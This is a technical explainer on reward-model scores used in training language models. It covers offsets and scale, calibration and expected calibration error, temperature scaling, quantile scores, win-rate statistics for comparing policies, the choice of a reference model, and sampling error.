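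The spread of the scores was much more stable, varying by only 4 to 15% between seeds. With a fixed recipe, the scale seems to be far more reproducible than the zero point, although the spread is an imperfect measure of scale because it pools all the prompts and so includes differences between their offsets. The spread varied more across model sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model had a larger spread than the 2.8-billion-parameter one despite being less accurate, even though a better reward model should separate responses more confidently. A score difference of 2 probably doesn't mean the same thing in both models.

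Reward models from different training runs can differ in how they rank responses, as well as in offset and scale. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each copy. The 25 summarisation reward models of the largest size had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Neither an offset nor a positive rescaling can change which summary scores highest, so subtracting a reference score won't remove this disagreement.

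Changing the training labels can also change the size of score differences with little effect on accuracy. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 small reward models using the Bradley-Terry loss and four variants of it. Some models had ordinary labels, which set the target probability that the chosen response wins to 1. Others had soft targets between 0.905 and 0.995, averaging about 0.96. A target of 0.96 keeps the score difference from growing without limit, because the loss for that pair is lowest at a difference of log(0.96 / 0.04), or 3.2.

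With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, giving each pair its own soft target reduced the average size of the score differences by 10%. The reduction was 17% when all pairs from the same data source shared one average target, and 18% when the researchers shuffled the individual targets among those pairs. Across all five losses, the reductions ranged from 7 to 22%. In every case, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the matching model with ordinary labels. A 22% reduction would shrink a score difference of 2 to about 1.56 and lower the implied preference probability from 0.88 to 0.83.

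The shuffling result is surprising because the shuffled targets were the same set of numbers. The size of the score differences depends on which pairs have which targets, as well as on how soft the targets are overall. Lin and colleagues derived the targets from a statistical model, not from people's stated confidence, and they didn't test which version's probabilities best matched human choices. So we can't tell from the experiment which scale was right, but it does show that we can't tell from accuracy either.

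A single multiplying factor doesn't fully account for the change. For one of the variant losses, Lin and colleagues rescaled the ordinary-label model's scores so that their average difference matched that of a soft-target model. When they then edited responses, for example by lengthening them or adding a positive or negative phrase, the soft-target model's scores still moved less than the rescaled ones, by about 3% of the ordinary model's average score difference. This discrepancy is small, but it suggests that converting one reward model's scores into another's may take more than rescaling.

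### What the usual repairs fix

Developers have several ways to make scores more comparable, and they fix different things.

| Repair | Constant shared by all prompts | Separate offset on each prompt | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift scores so that references average zero | removed | remains | unchanged |
| Penalise the squared sum of each pair's scores | removed | set by the training responses | not fixed |
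| Penalise the squared mean of each batch | pushed towards zero | mostly remains | not fixed |
| Whiten, removing the mean | removed within the batch | remains | becomes the batch's standard deviation |
| Whiten, keeping the mean | remains | remains | becomes the batch's standard deviation |
| Subtract a reference response's score | removed | removed | unchanged |

The shift that Stiennon and colleagues used subtracts the same number on every prompt. If C(x) is 5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half, the average offset is already zero, so the shift removes neither offset. In the reproduction, the authors' summaries of their posts about the friend and the television still scored −1.66 and 1.34 after the same shift. A new summary that scored exactly zero would have an 84% chance of beating the author's summary on the first post and a 21% chance on the second. Even when references average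 zero, you can't tell from a response's score alone how it compares with the reference on its own prompt.

Part of the gap between the two authors' scores may exist because one wrote a better summary, but the scores alone don't show how much of the gap is quality and how much is the offset. Subtracting the reference's score removes both, so the result is always relative to that particular reference, whether the reference is good or bad.

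Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the offset during training, by adding a small penalty for each pair:

η × (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

where η is a small positive number. (Their printed formula adds this term to a log-likelihood that training maximises, so it should have a minus sign.) A reward model can reduce the penalty to zero without changing any score difference, by centring the pair on zero. A pair that differs by 1 then gets scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Very large differences cost nothing either, as long as the scores are symmetric, so the penalty does nothing to fix the unit.

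With this penalty, a score of zero means halfway between the two training responses on that prompt. Different reward models trained on the same data then have roughly the same zero on each prompt, which is necessary for taking the median across an ensemble. But scores can't be compared between prompts. If both training responses were excellent on one prompt and both were poor on another, a score of zero describes a much better response on the first. New prompts have no training responses to set the zero, so it depends on how the network generalises.

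The method of Hong and colleagues, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, penalises the square of the average score over a whole training batch. Two prompts with offsets of 5 and −5 cancel if they are in the same batch, and the penalty is then zero. Over many random batches of n pairs, the expected penalty is

(average midpoint)² + (variance of the midpoints) / n

where a pair's midpoint is the average of its two scores. There is therefore some pressure on the separate offsets, but it weakens as batches get larger. Hong and colleagues had a different purpose in any case, which was to stop extreme hidden states and scores from developing. They report that a policy trained with the regularised reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat models. That is a good reason to use the method, but not a reason to read the resulting scores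 as absolute.

Whitening subtracts the average score of a batch and divides by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues describe an optional version for reinforcement learning that adds the average back afterwards, so only the scale changes. Whitening gives a convenient unit for training, but score differences in that unit are no longer log-odds, so their sigmoid isn't a preference probability. The unit also depends on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose scores on any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, while offsets between prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The batch's standard deviation is then about 3.2, and a same-prompt difference of 1 shrinks to 0.32.

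None of these methods puts the scores back in units of log-odds. To do that, developers need human choices that the reward model wasn't trained on, which they can use to fit one scaling constant, called a temperature.

Sun and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. The probability of such a label would depend on C(x₁) − C(x₂), so enough of these comparisons would determine all the offsets up to one shared constant. They argue that the labels would also be more reliable, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. The mathematical argument assumes that people can rate answers to unrelated questions on one common scale. It's not obvious what it would mean to prefer a correct answer about the capital of Australia to a mediocre plan for making peace with a neighbour.

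### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that for many purposes the unit doesn't matter. If the goal is to find good responses, the learned reward r̂ only has to put them in the same order as the true reward r:

(r̂(1) − r̂(2)) × (r(1) − r(2)) > 0 for any two distinct responses

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* uses the term "order consistency" for ranking responses in the same order as the true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is order-consistent, even one that distorts every implied probability. The paper compares this with ordinary image or text classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though the stated probabilities are often overconfident. It treats the Bradley-Terry loss as one option among several. As an alternative, it proposes training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a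 single response won its comparison, and using the classifier's logit as the score.

The argument is clearly right for best-of-N selection, where only the ranking matters. But the definition also allows the two responses to have different prompts. Ordinary preference data compares responses to the same prompt, so it can give the correct order within each prompt but can't guarantee it across prompts, where the offset can differ.

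Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model agrees closely enough with noisy labels, it will mostly agree with the true order. The theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels, but the best reward models in the table above agree with 69%. It therefore gives little assurance about reward models like these, although the simpler point about selection doesn't depend on the theorem.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of score differences matters as well as their order. In the formula for the best policy, a score difference d multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(d / β), so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. Developers can correct for that by tuning β, but not for a transformation that enlarges some differences and shrinks others.

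Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that squeezed differences also slow training. Suppose two reward models rank four responses identically, but one scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other 0, 2.9, 2.95 and 3. If the policy already avoids the worst response and produces the other three equally often, the variance of its scores is 400 times smaller under the second model. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, a factor of about 7 here. Rescaling the whole range wouldn't help, because both models already use the range from 0 to 3. In their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model separated the policy's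 responses more widely.

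## Do the implied probabilities match what people choose?

The sigmoid of a score difference predicts the probability that people will choose one response over the other, which researchers can test against people's actual choices. A reward model is calibrated if its predictions match those choices at every level of probability. For example, among pairs where it implies a probability of 0.88, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. A single choice can't show whether a predicted probability between 0 and 1 was right, so researchers have to test calibration on groups of pairs.

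### How to measure calibration

The test uses pairs of responses that people have compared and that weren't in the reward model's training data. Researchers score both responses in each pair, sort the pairs into bins by score difference, and plot how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each bin against the sigmoid curve. Points below the curve mean that the reward model is overconfident, meaning its score differences are too large for how often people chose the higher-scoring response, and points above it mean that the model is underconfident. Many papers put the implied probability on the horizontal axis instead of the score difference, which turns the curve into a diagonal line, and call the result a reliability diagram.

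The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between prediction and observation, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n_b / n) × |observed_b − predicted_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose people have judged 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| Typical score difference | Pairs | Predicted share | Observed share | Gap |
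| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. This reward model is overconfident in every bin. Its probabilities imply people will agree with it on 77% of pairs, but people agree with it on 68%.

It's easy to get the order of the responses wrong in this calculation. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, so if you compute the probability that the first response wins, the observed share is 1 in every bin, whatever the reward model predicted. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.73 on every pair would appear to have an ECE of 0.39. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair twice, the second time with the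 order and the label reversed. Putting the higher-scoring response first, as in the table, also works. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which deals with control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so the reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it gives every response the same score, it implies a probability of 0.5 for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated when each pair counts in both orders but doesn't distinguish between any two responses. A small ECE can also come from chance rather than miscalibration. With 100 pairs per bin, the observed shares fluctuate enough that a perfectly calibrated model will typically have an ECE of around three percentage points.

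### Early results

In 2022, Bai and colleagues plotted their reward models' accuracy against the score difference and drew the sigmoid curve over the plot. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, so crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the scores implied. The team concluded that the scores could predict how often people would prefer one policy's responses to another's, as long as the people resembled its crowdworkers and the scores stayed within the range it had tested. The result doesn't cover the near-ties that the team had dropped from its data.

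Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and the higher they set it, the less often the reward model gave the higher score to the response people had chosen. They give three reasons. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. The third reason would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, which should be right only 62% of the time when scores differ by 0.5. To show miscalibration, accuracy would have to fall more than the smaller score differences predict, and a plot of accuracy against the threshold can't show that on its own.

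Despite good calibration on the crowdworkers' pairs, the largest reward model made three high-confidence mistakes on a separate set of comparisons. Each time, it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, the higher-scoring answer gives the wrong number of electors. Anthropic researchers had written that answer, while all the training comparisons were between responses from language models. Bai and colleagues think this mismatch may explain the error.

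Huang and colleagues made the same kind of plot for their summarisation models in 2024. Accuracy rose with the score difference, but the points didn't follow the ideal curve. They suspect the cause is the validation data, which compares 241 pairings of summary sources, while the training data compares 47. The smallest reward model matched the annotators' choices on 51% of the pairs in one validation batch and 77% in another. Unless its score differences were much smaller in the first batch, no single curve could fit both.

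Their figures also show that the reward model was right more often when annotators felt strongly. The validation data records each annotator's confidence as a number from 1 to 9, and the largest model's accuracy was as follows:

| Recorded confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

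Huang and colleagues were puzzled that accuracy was high at the lowest confidence. This is probably because the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. Accuracy is lowest in the middle of the scale and nearly symmetrical around it, and the value 5, which would be a tie, doesn't appear.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies report fairly low calibration errors, but mostly against benchmark labels. *RewardUQ* trained several kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preference labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs in which one response is marked as better. For models built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1. The smaller models' probabilities clustered around 0.5 and were slightly overconfident on pairs where they clearly favored one response. The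 errors were low partly because the team had already ruled out training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on how users reacted to chatbot answers in real conversations. The model predicts which of four levels of satisfaction a response will produce, and its score is the average predicted level, from 1 to 4. Score differences therefore can't exceed 3 and aren't log-odds, so the team fitted a curve to convert them into probabilities. They fitted it on half of the pairs in one part of the RM-Bench benchmark and tested it on the other half. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Because both halves come from the same benchmark, the result doesn't show that the curve would work on pairs from other sources.

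Predictions were also more accurate when the score difference was larger. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a difference above 0.2, about half the total, accuracy was 87%. Accuracy on all the pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on the model's size, so it must have been around 67 to 70% on the pairs they left out.

Calibration on choices among several responses is a related but separate property. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested existing reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and the task is to find the best one. They extended the Bradley-Terry model to give response i the probability

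exp(r(i)) / [exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4))]

which reduces to the sigmoid of the score difference when there are only two responses. More accurate reward models tended to be better calibrated, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that an answer can be partly on topic, whereas a small slip makes a mathematical answer simply wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide there. They also prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on the best of a set don't imply each other. A low error on this benchmark therefore isn't proof that the pairwise probabilities are right.

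The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.18%, down from 26.72% for the language model it started from. This error measures how well the model's probabilities that a single response is bad, normal or good match labels that GPT-4o and humans had checked. The version with the lowest error was also trained on labels of this kind. If two responses are both almost certainly good, accurate probabilities of this kind give very little information about which one people would choose.

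Benchmark labels are also a poor substitute for people's choices, because a benchmark records one response as better even if 30% of people would prefer the other. Peng and colleagues tested INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It picked the response marked as better in 95% of RewardBench pairs but agreed with people on only 64% of the pairs in PPE Human, a benchmark of human preferences. To be calibrated on both, it would have to produce far smaller score differences on PPE Human. None of these 2026 results therefore shows that a score difference of 2 means 88% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response. The closest evidence is still the 2022 plot for Anthropic's helpfulness models, which covers one company's data and crowdworkers.

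### Correcting the scale

If a reward model's score differences are consistently too large or too small, developers can correct them with a single number, the temperature T:

P(candidate preferred) = σ(score difference / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. Developers choose T by collecting human choices on pairs that the reward model wasn't trained on and minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over them, leaving the reward model unchanged. They use new pairs because the reward model may have memorised its training labels, and fitting T to those would push the probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

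In the example with 1,000 pairs, the best temperature is almost exactly 2. At that temperature, a score difference of 4 implies a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98, a difference of 2 implies 0.73, and a difference of 0.5 implies 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.005.

A few hundred labels may be too few. With 1,000 pairs like those in the example, the 95% confidence interval for T runs from about 1.7 to 2.4. With 100 pairs, it runs from about 1.3 to 4, so a score difference of 4 could imply a probability anywhere from 0.73 to 0.95. When labels are scarce, developers can use cross-fitting, which lets them use every label for both fitting and testing. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) does this for language models' confidence in their answers, splitting the data into ten parts and correcting each part with a fit to the other nine.

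Platt scaling is a slightly more general correction with two fitted numbers:

P(candidate preferred) = σ(a × score difference + b)

*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. This special case is usually the better choice for comparing two responses, because swapping them changes the sign of the score difference, and the two probabilities add up to 1 only if b is zero. Even if the higher-scoring response always comes first, a non-zero b gives tied responses a probability other than 0.5. Peng and colleagues included b in their fit.

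A third method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that can have any shape as long as it never slopes downwards. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which is about reward models for individual reasoning steps, describes it as an alternative to temperature scaling that assumes no particular formula. It can correct a reward model that is overconfident at large differences and underconfident at small ones, which a single temperature can't. But it needs enough labels to estimate the whole curve.

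### What a temperature can't fix

Dividing a score difference by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign, so the reward model in the example still gives the higher score to the response people chose in 68% of pairs after the correction. On the election question, a higher temperature would lower the implied probability that the misleading answer is better, but the probability would stay above 50%.

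One temperature also can't fit several kinds of prompt that need different corrections. Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.8 on both mathematics and casual chat, but people choose that response 90% of the time for mathematics and 70% for chat. With equal numbers of each, people choose it 80% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero even though the probability is 10 points too low for mathematics and 10 points too high for chat. Computing the ECE for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem, but fixing it requires a separate temperature for each kind and enough human labels to fit them all.

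The same applies to different groups of people. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of annotators with shared values its own temperature, which the model learns along with the scores. When a judgement reflects several sets of values, the model uses the average of their temperatures.

Even within one kind of prompt, people disagree about some pairs of responses and agree about others, yet the score differences can be similar in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found this in two large, leading reward models that they hadn't trained, as well as in their own. This problem is more serious than a wrong scale, because any correction based only on the score difference must give the same probability to a contested pair and an uncontested pair with the same difference. To distinguish them, a reward model has to output more than a single score per response.

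Developers also need to refit the temperature whenever they retrain the reward model, because the scale of its scores can change even when its accuracy hardly does. This happened in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

A change in the policy can also make the temperature inaccurate, because developers fitted it to people's judgments of particular kinds of responses. Roitman (2026) warns in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for practitioners, that a correction becomes invalid as the policy improves in training. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their reward models became less reliable at the higher scores that training produces. To use the probabilities for a newly trained policy, developers should therefore collect human choices on that policy's responses and refit the temperature.

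### Another meaning of calibration: the quantile score

Some papers use "calibration" for a procedure that doesn't involve people's choices at all. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace a response's raw score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They call the result the calibrated reward, but "quantile score" is less confusing. If z is a random response from the reference policy, the quantile score of response y is

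q(x, y) = P[r(x, y) > r(x, z)] + ½ P[r(x, y) = r(x, z)]

A quantile score of 0.9 means the response scores higher than 90% of what the reference policy would write for that prompt, ignoring ties.

The average quantile score of a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy. To see why, draw one response y from the policy and one response z from the reference policy, and award the policy 1 point if y scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. For a fixed y, the average award over all possible z is q(x, y), by definition. Averaging over y as well gives

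average of q(x, y) = P(y scores higher than z) + ½ P(tie)

which is the policy's hard win rate on the prompt: the chance of scoring higher than the reference policy, with ties counted as half. If the policy is the reference policy itself, the average is 0.5 by symmetry. Without ties, its responses' quantile scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, for any prompt and any reward model.

The quantile score depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so the prompt offset, the scale and any other strictly increasing transformation have no effect on it. This makes quantile scores comparable across prompts in a way that raw scores aren't, as long as the reference policy stays the same.

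In practice, researchers estimate the quantile by sampling K responses from the reference policy and counting how many of them score lower, with ties as half. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt. They give a bound on the error that holds for all responses to a prompt at once:

error ≤ √[log(2/δ) / (2K)] with probability at least 1 − δ

For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 740 samples per prompt. With a single reference response (K = 1), the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

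Balashankar and colleagues compared raw scores with quantiles on ten random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scored them with a reward model trained on the same dataset, and plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts, the points were far from the straight line that would mean perfect calibration by their definition, and the size of the deviation varied by prompt. They conclude that reward models are typically miscalibrated.

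That conclusion doesn't apply to the implied preference probabilities, because even a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would usually fail this test. If the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, correct log-odds will too, and plotting rank against score will give an S-shape instead of a straight line. The ten prompts do show that the same increase in score can move a response past many of the reference policy's responses on one prompt and past few on another.

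The quantile score discards the size of score differences. In the example below, the reference policy produced four responses to each of two prompts, and the candidate scores higher than all four on both prompts.

| | Reference scores | Candidate's score | Quantile score | Average implied preference probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | −3, −1, 0, 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.52 |

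If the reward model is calibrated, people would usually prefer the candidate on the first prompt and have almost no preference on the second, but the candidate's quantile score is 1 on both. Raising the candidate's score on the first prompt from 3 to 10 wouldn't change its quantile score. On the second prompt, lowering the candidate's score from 0.11 to −0.01, a trivial change in log-odds, would drop its quantile score from 1 to 0.

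## How should two policies be compared with these scores?

To compare two policies, researchers usually give both the same prompts, score all the responses with one reward model and reduce the score differences to a single number. Three such numbers are in common use, and they can disagree about which policy is better. Let d be the candidate policy's score minus the reference policy's score on one prompt. Over all the prompts,

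mean score difference = average of d

hard win rate = share of prompts where d > 0, plus half the share where d = 0

soft win rate = average of σ(d)

Suppose the candidate scores 0.5 higher than the reference on nine prompts and 9 lower on the tenth.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result | Policy it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard win rate | 9 / 10 | 90% | candidate |
| Soft win rate | (9 × 0.622 + 0.0001) / 10 | 56% | candidate, narrowly |
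| Mean score difference | (9 × 0.5 − 9) / 10 | −0.45 | reference |

Applying the sigmoid to the mean difference of −0.45 gives 39%, but this isn't the win rate on these prompts. It would be the soft win rate only if every prompt had that same difference.

The sigmoid of an average differs from the average of the sigmoids because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. If the tenth difference were −18 instead of −9, the mean would fall to −1.35 and its sigmoid to 21%. The soft win rate would still be 56%, because the candidate's chance of winning on the tenth prompt was already close to zero. The two can also differ without an outlier. In the earlier Elo example, they were 73% and 55%.

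The hard win rate is how often the reward model scores the candidate's response higher. If the reward model is calibrated, the soft win rate is the probability that a person would prefer the candidate's response on a randomly chosen prompt. The mean difference is the candidate's average lead in log-odds, and it is the closest of the three to what reinforcement learning maximises, because the training reward is itself a score.

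The mean difference reacts to rare disasters, but a difference of −9 could also come from an obvious, harmless flaw such as a spelling mistake. The soft win rate is the best of the three measures for finding out which policy people would choose more often, provided that someone has checked the calibration. When the mean difference favors the other policy, the cause is usually a few prompts, and researchers should read the responses to them.

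### What happens when the scores change units

The prompt offset cancels in every d, so it affects none of the three statistics, but rescaling affects some of them. Every rescaling in this table multiplies the scores by a positive number.

| Statistic | Prompt offset | Same rescaling on all prompts | Different rescaling on each prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score difference | unchanged | size changes, sign doesn't | size and sign can change |
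| Hard win rate | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Soft win rate | unchanged | changes and can cross 50% | changes and can cross 50% |

In the example with ten prompts, dividing the scores on the tenth prompt by 10 changes the score difference on that prompt from −9 to −0.9 and the mean difference from −0.45 to +0.36. The hard win rate stays at 90%.

An error in the temperature rescales all the scores by the same factor, but it can still exaggerate the result of a comparison or even change which policy the soft win rate favours. With a temperature of 3, the soft win rate in the example falls from 56% to 49%. At high temperatures, all the scaled differences are small and the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so the soft win rate is close to 0.5 plus a quarter of the mean scaled difference. It is therefore above 50% when the mean difference is positive and below 50% when it is negative.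 At very low temperatures, every probability is close to 0 or 1, so the soft win rate approaches the hard win rate.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for judging policies by the hard win rate, computed from the true reward instead of a reward model's scores. They call the expected true reward "a somewhat artificial construct" because people observe only comparisons, never the true reward as a number. They also object to measuring a reward model's error by squared distance from the true reward, because doubling all the scores changes that error without changing which response best-of-N picks.

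Comparing policies by win rate instead of expected reward can change the conclusion. An earlier analysis, which measured policies by expected reward, found best-of-N selection suboptimal. Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model orders most pairs of responses correctly. They also show that ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a high expected reward.

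Their argument about the arbitrary unit is convincing, but the hard win rate, like the quantile score, doesn't reflect how close each comparison was. Eisenstein and colleagues also report the average score, which makes it easy to spot a policy that wins often but only by tiny margins.

### Policies can beat one another in a circle

On a single prompt, a reward model can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each response has only one score. Across several prompts, its win rates can do exactly that:

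| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B beats A on prompts 1 and 2, C beats B on prompts 1 and 3, and A beats C on prompts 2 and 3, so the winner of each pair has a hard win rate of 67%. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority votes over three options form a cycle. Here, prompts take the place of voters. The soft win rates form the same cycle, at 53% each.

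The mean score difference can't put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, because A's average lead over B plus B's average lead over C always equals A's average lead over C. In this example, all three policies tie. The mean difference therefore always gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking is meaningful only if a unit of score means the same on every prompt. The hard win rate doesn't need a common unit, but it can produce such a cycle instead of a ranking.

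Comparing two policies only through a shared reference can rank them wrongly when their wins form a circle, with A beating C, C beating B, and B beating A. In this example, B beats A on two prompts out of three, but with C as the reference, A has a win rate of 67% and B has 33%. With A or B as the reference, the policy with the higher win rate also loses to the other one directly.

Once a reward model has scored every response, researchers can compare any two policies directly by subtracting their scores, with no further scoring needed. A shared reference mainly saves work when the judge is a language model that has to read two responses at a time. Comparing every pair of 22 policies takes 231 comparisons per prompt, while comparing each policy with one reference takes about 22.

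Exact circles between whole policies seem to be rare. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses of 20 models in every pairing. Unlike a reward model, such a judge can contradict itself on a single prompt. In the sets of three models they examined, it did so on 4 to 8% of prompts, most often when the three were similarly good. But after averaging over all prompts and both presentation orders, they found no circles among the 20 models.

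The ranking of the models still depended on the reference, because the sizes of win rates can be inconsistent even when there is no loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Xu and colleagues got more reliable rankings by comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength, to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

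### Choosing a reference

Sometimes a shared reference is unavoidable, for example when the other policy's responses are no longer available and you have only its published win rate against a standard model. If the reference is much weaker or much stronger than both candidates, their win rates will barely differ. Suppose two candidates score 6 and 8 higher than a weak reference on every prompt. Both have a hard win rate of 100%, and their soft win rates are 99.75% and 99.97%. With a reference halfway between them, the soft win rates would be 27% and 73%. The mean score difference doesn't have this problem, because the reference's score cancels when you subtract one candidate's mean from the other's.

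Recording only whether each candidate beats the reference loses information about how the candidates compare with each other. If k of M candidates beat the reference on a prompt and the rest lose, these outcomes distinguish only k × (M − k) of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of candidates. With 20 candidates, that is 100 of 190 pairs when ten win, 36 when two win, and none when all lose.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with language-model judges in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 user requests, and checked how closely each resulting ranking matched the one from comparing every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The worst was o3, the strongest model,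 with a correlation of 0.82. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other model, so those requests didn't help rank the others. References near the bottom of the ranking also did poorly.

A request is informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. The average share of informative requests ranged from 45% with o3 as the reference to 61% with o3 Mini. The lower this share, the more requests a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative requests, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 1,012 requests in total with o3 Mini as the reference and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. If the better model wins 60% of the informative requests, 153 are enough. Taking account of how clear each win was lowered the total for the 55%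 case from 1,143 to 930 with an average reference.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly when there are up to three models. If there is a natural baseline, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, they recommend using it as the reference. For longer rankings, they suggest a mid-ranked reference. A pilot with ten requests was enough to identify the least informative references. The right choice also changes over time, since a reference that ranked in the middle of last year's models may rank near the bottom of this year's.

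### How much of the difference is chance?

All three statistics come from a limited number of prompts and usually one response per prompt, so some of the difference between two policies is due to chance. Using the same prompts for both policies removes much of this noise. Suppose prompt offsets have a standard deviation of 3, and each policy's scores vary around the offset with a standard deviation of 1. If the policies answer 400 different prompts each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is √[(10 + 10) / 400], or 0.22. If they answer the same 400 prompts, the offsets cancel and the standard error is √(2 / 400), or 0.07. Getting the same precision without pairing would take ten times as many prompts.

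Sampling several responses per prompt reduces a different part of the error. If the candidate's true lead varies between prompts with variance V, and drawing one response from each policy adds variance W, then with n prompts and k responses per policy on each,

standard error of the mean difference = √[(V + W/k) / n]

With V = 1, W = 2 and 400 prompts, raising k from 1 to 4 lowers the standard error from 0.087 to 0.061. Keeping k at 1 and using four times as many prompts would lower it to 0.043. Adding prompts is therefore better than raising k, unless new prompts are scarce.

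Four responses from each policy make 16 pairs per prompt, but the pairs aren't independent, because one unusually good response wins in four of them. Clinical trials have the same problem when statisticians compare every treated patient with every control patient. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) describes the standard solution, basing the variance on each patient's average result rather than on the individual pairs. For policies, it's simplest to compute one win rate per prompt and treat each prompt as one observation.

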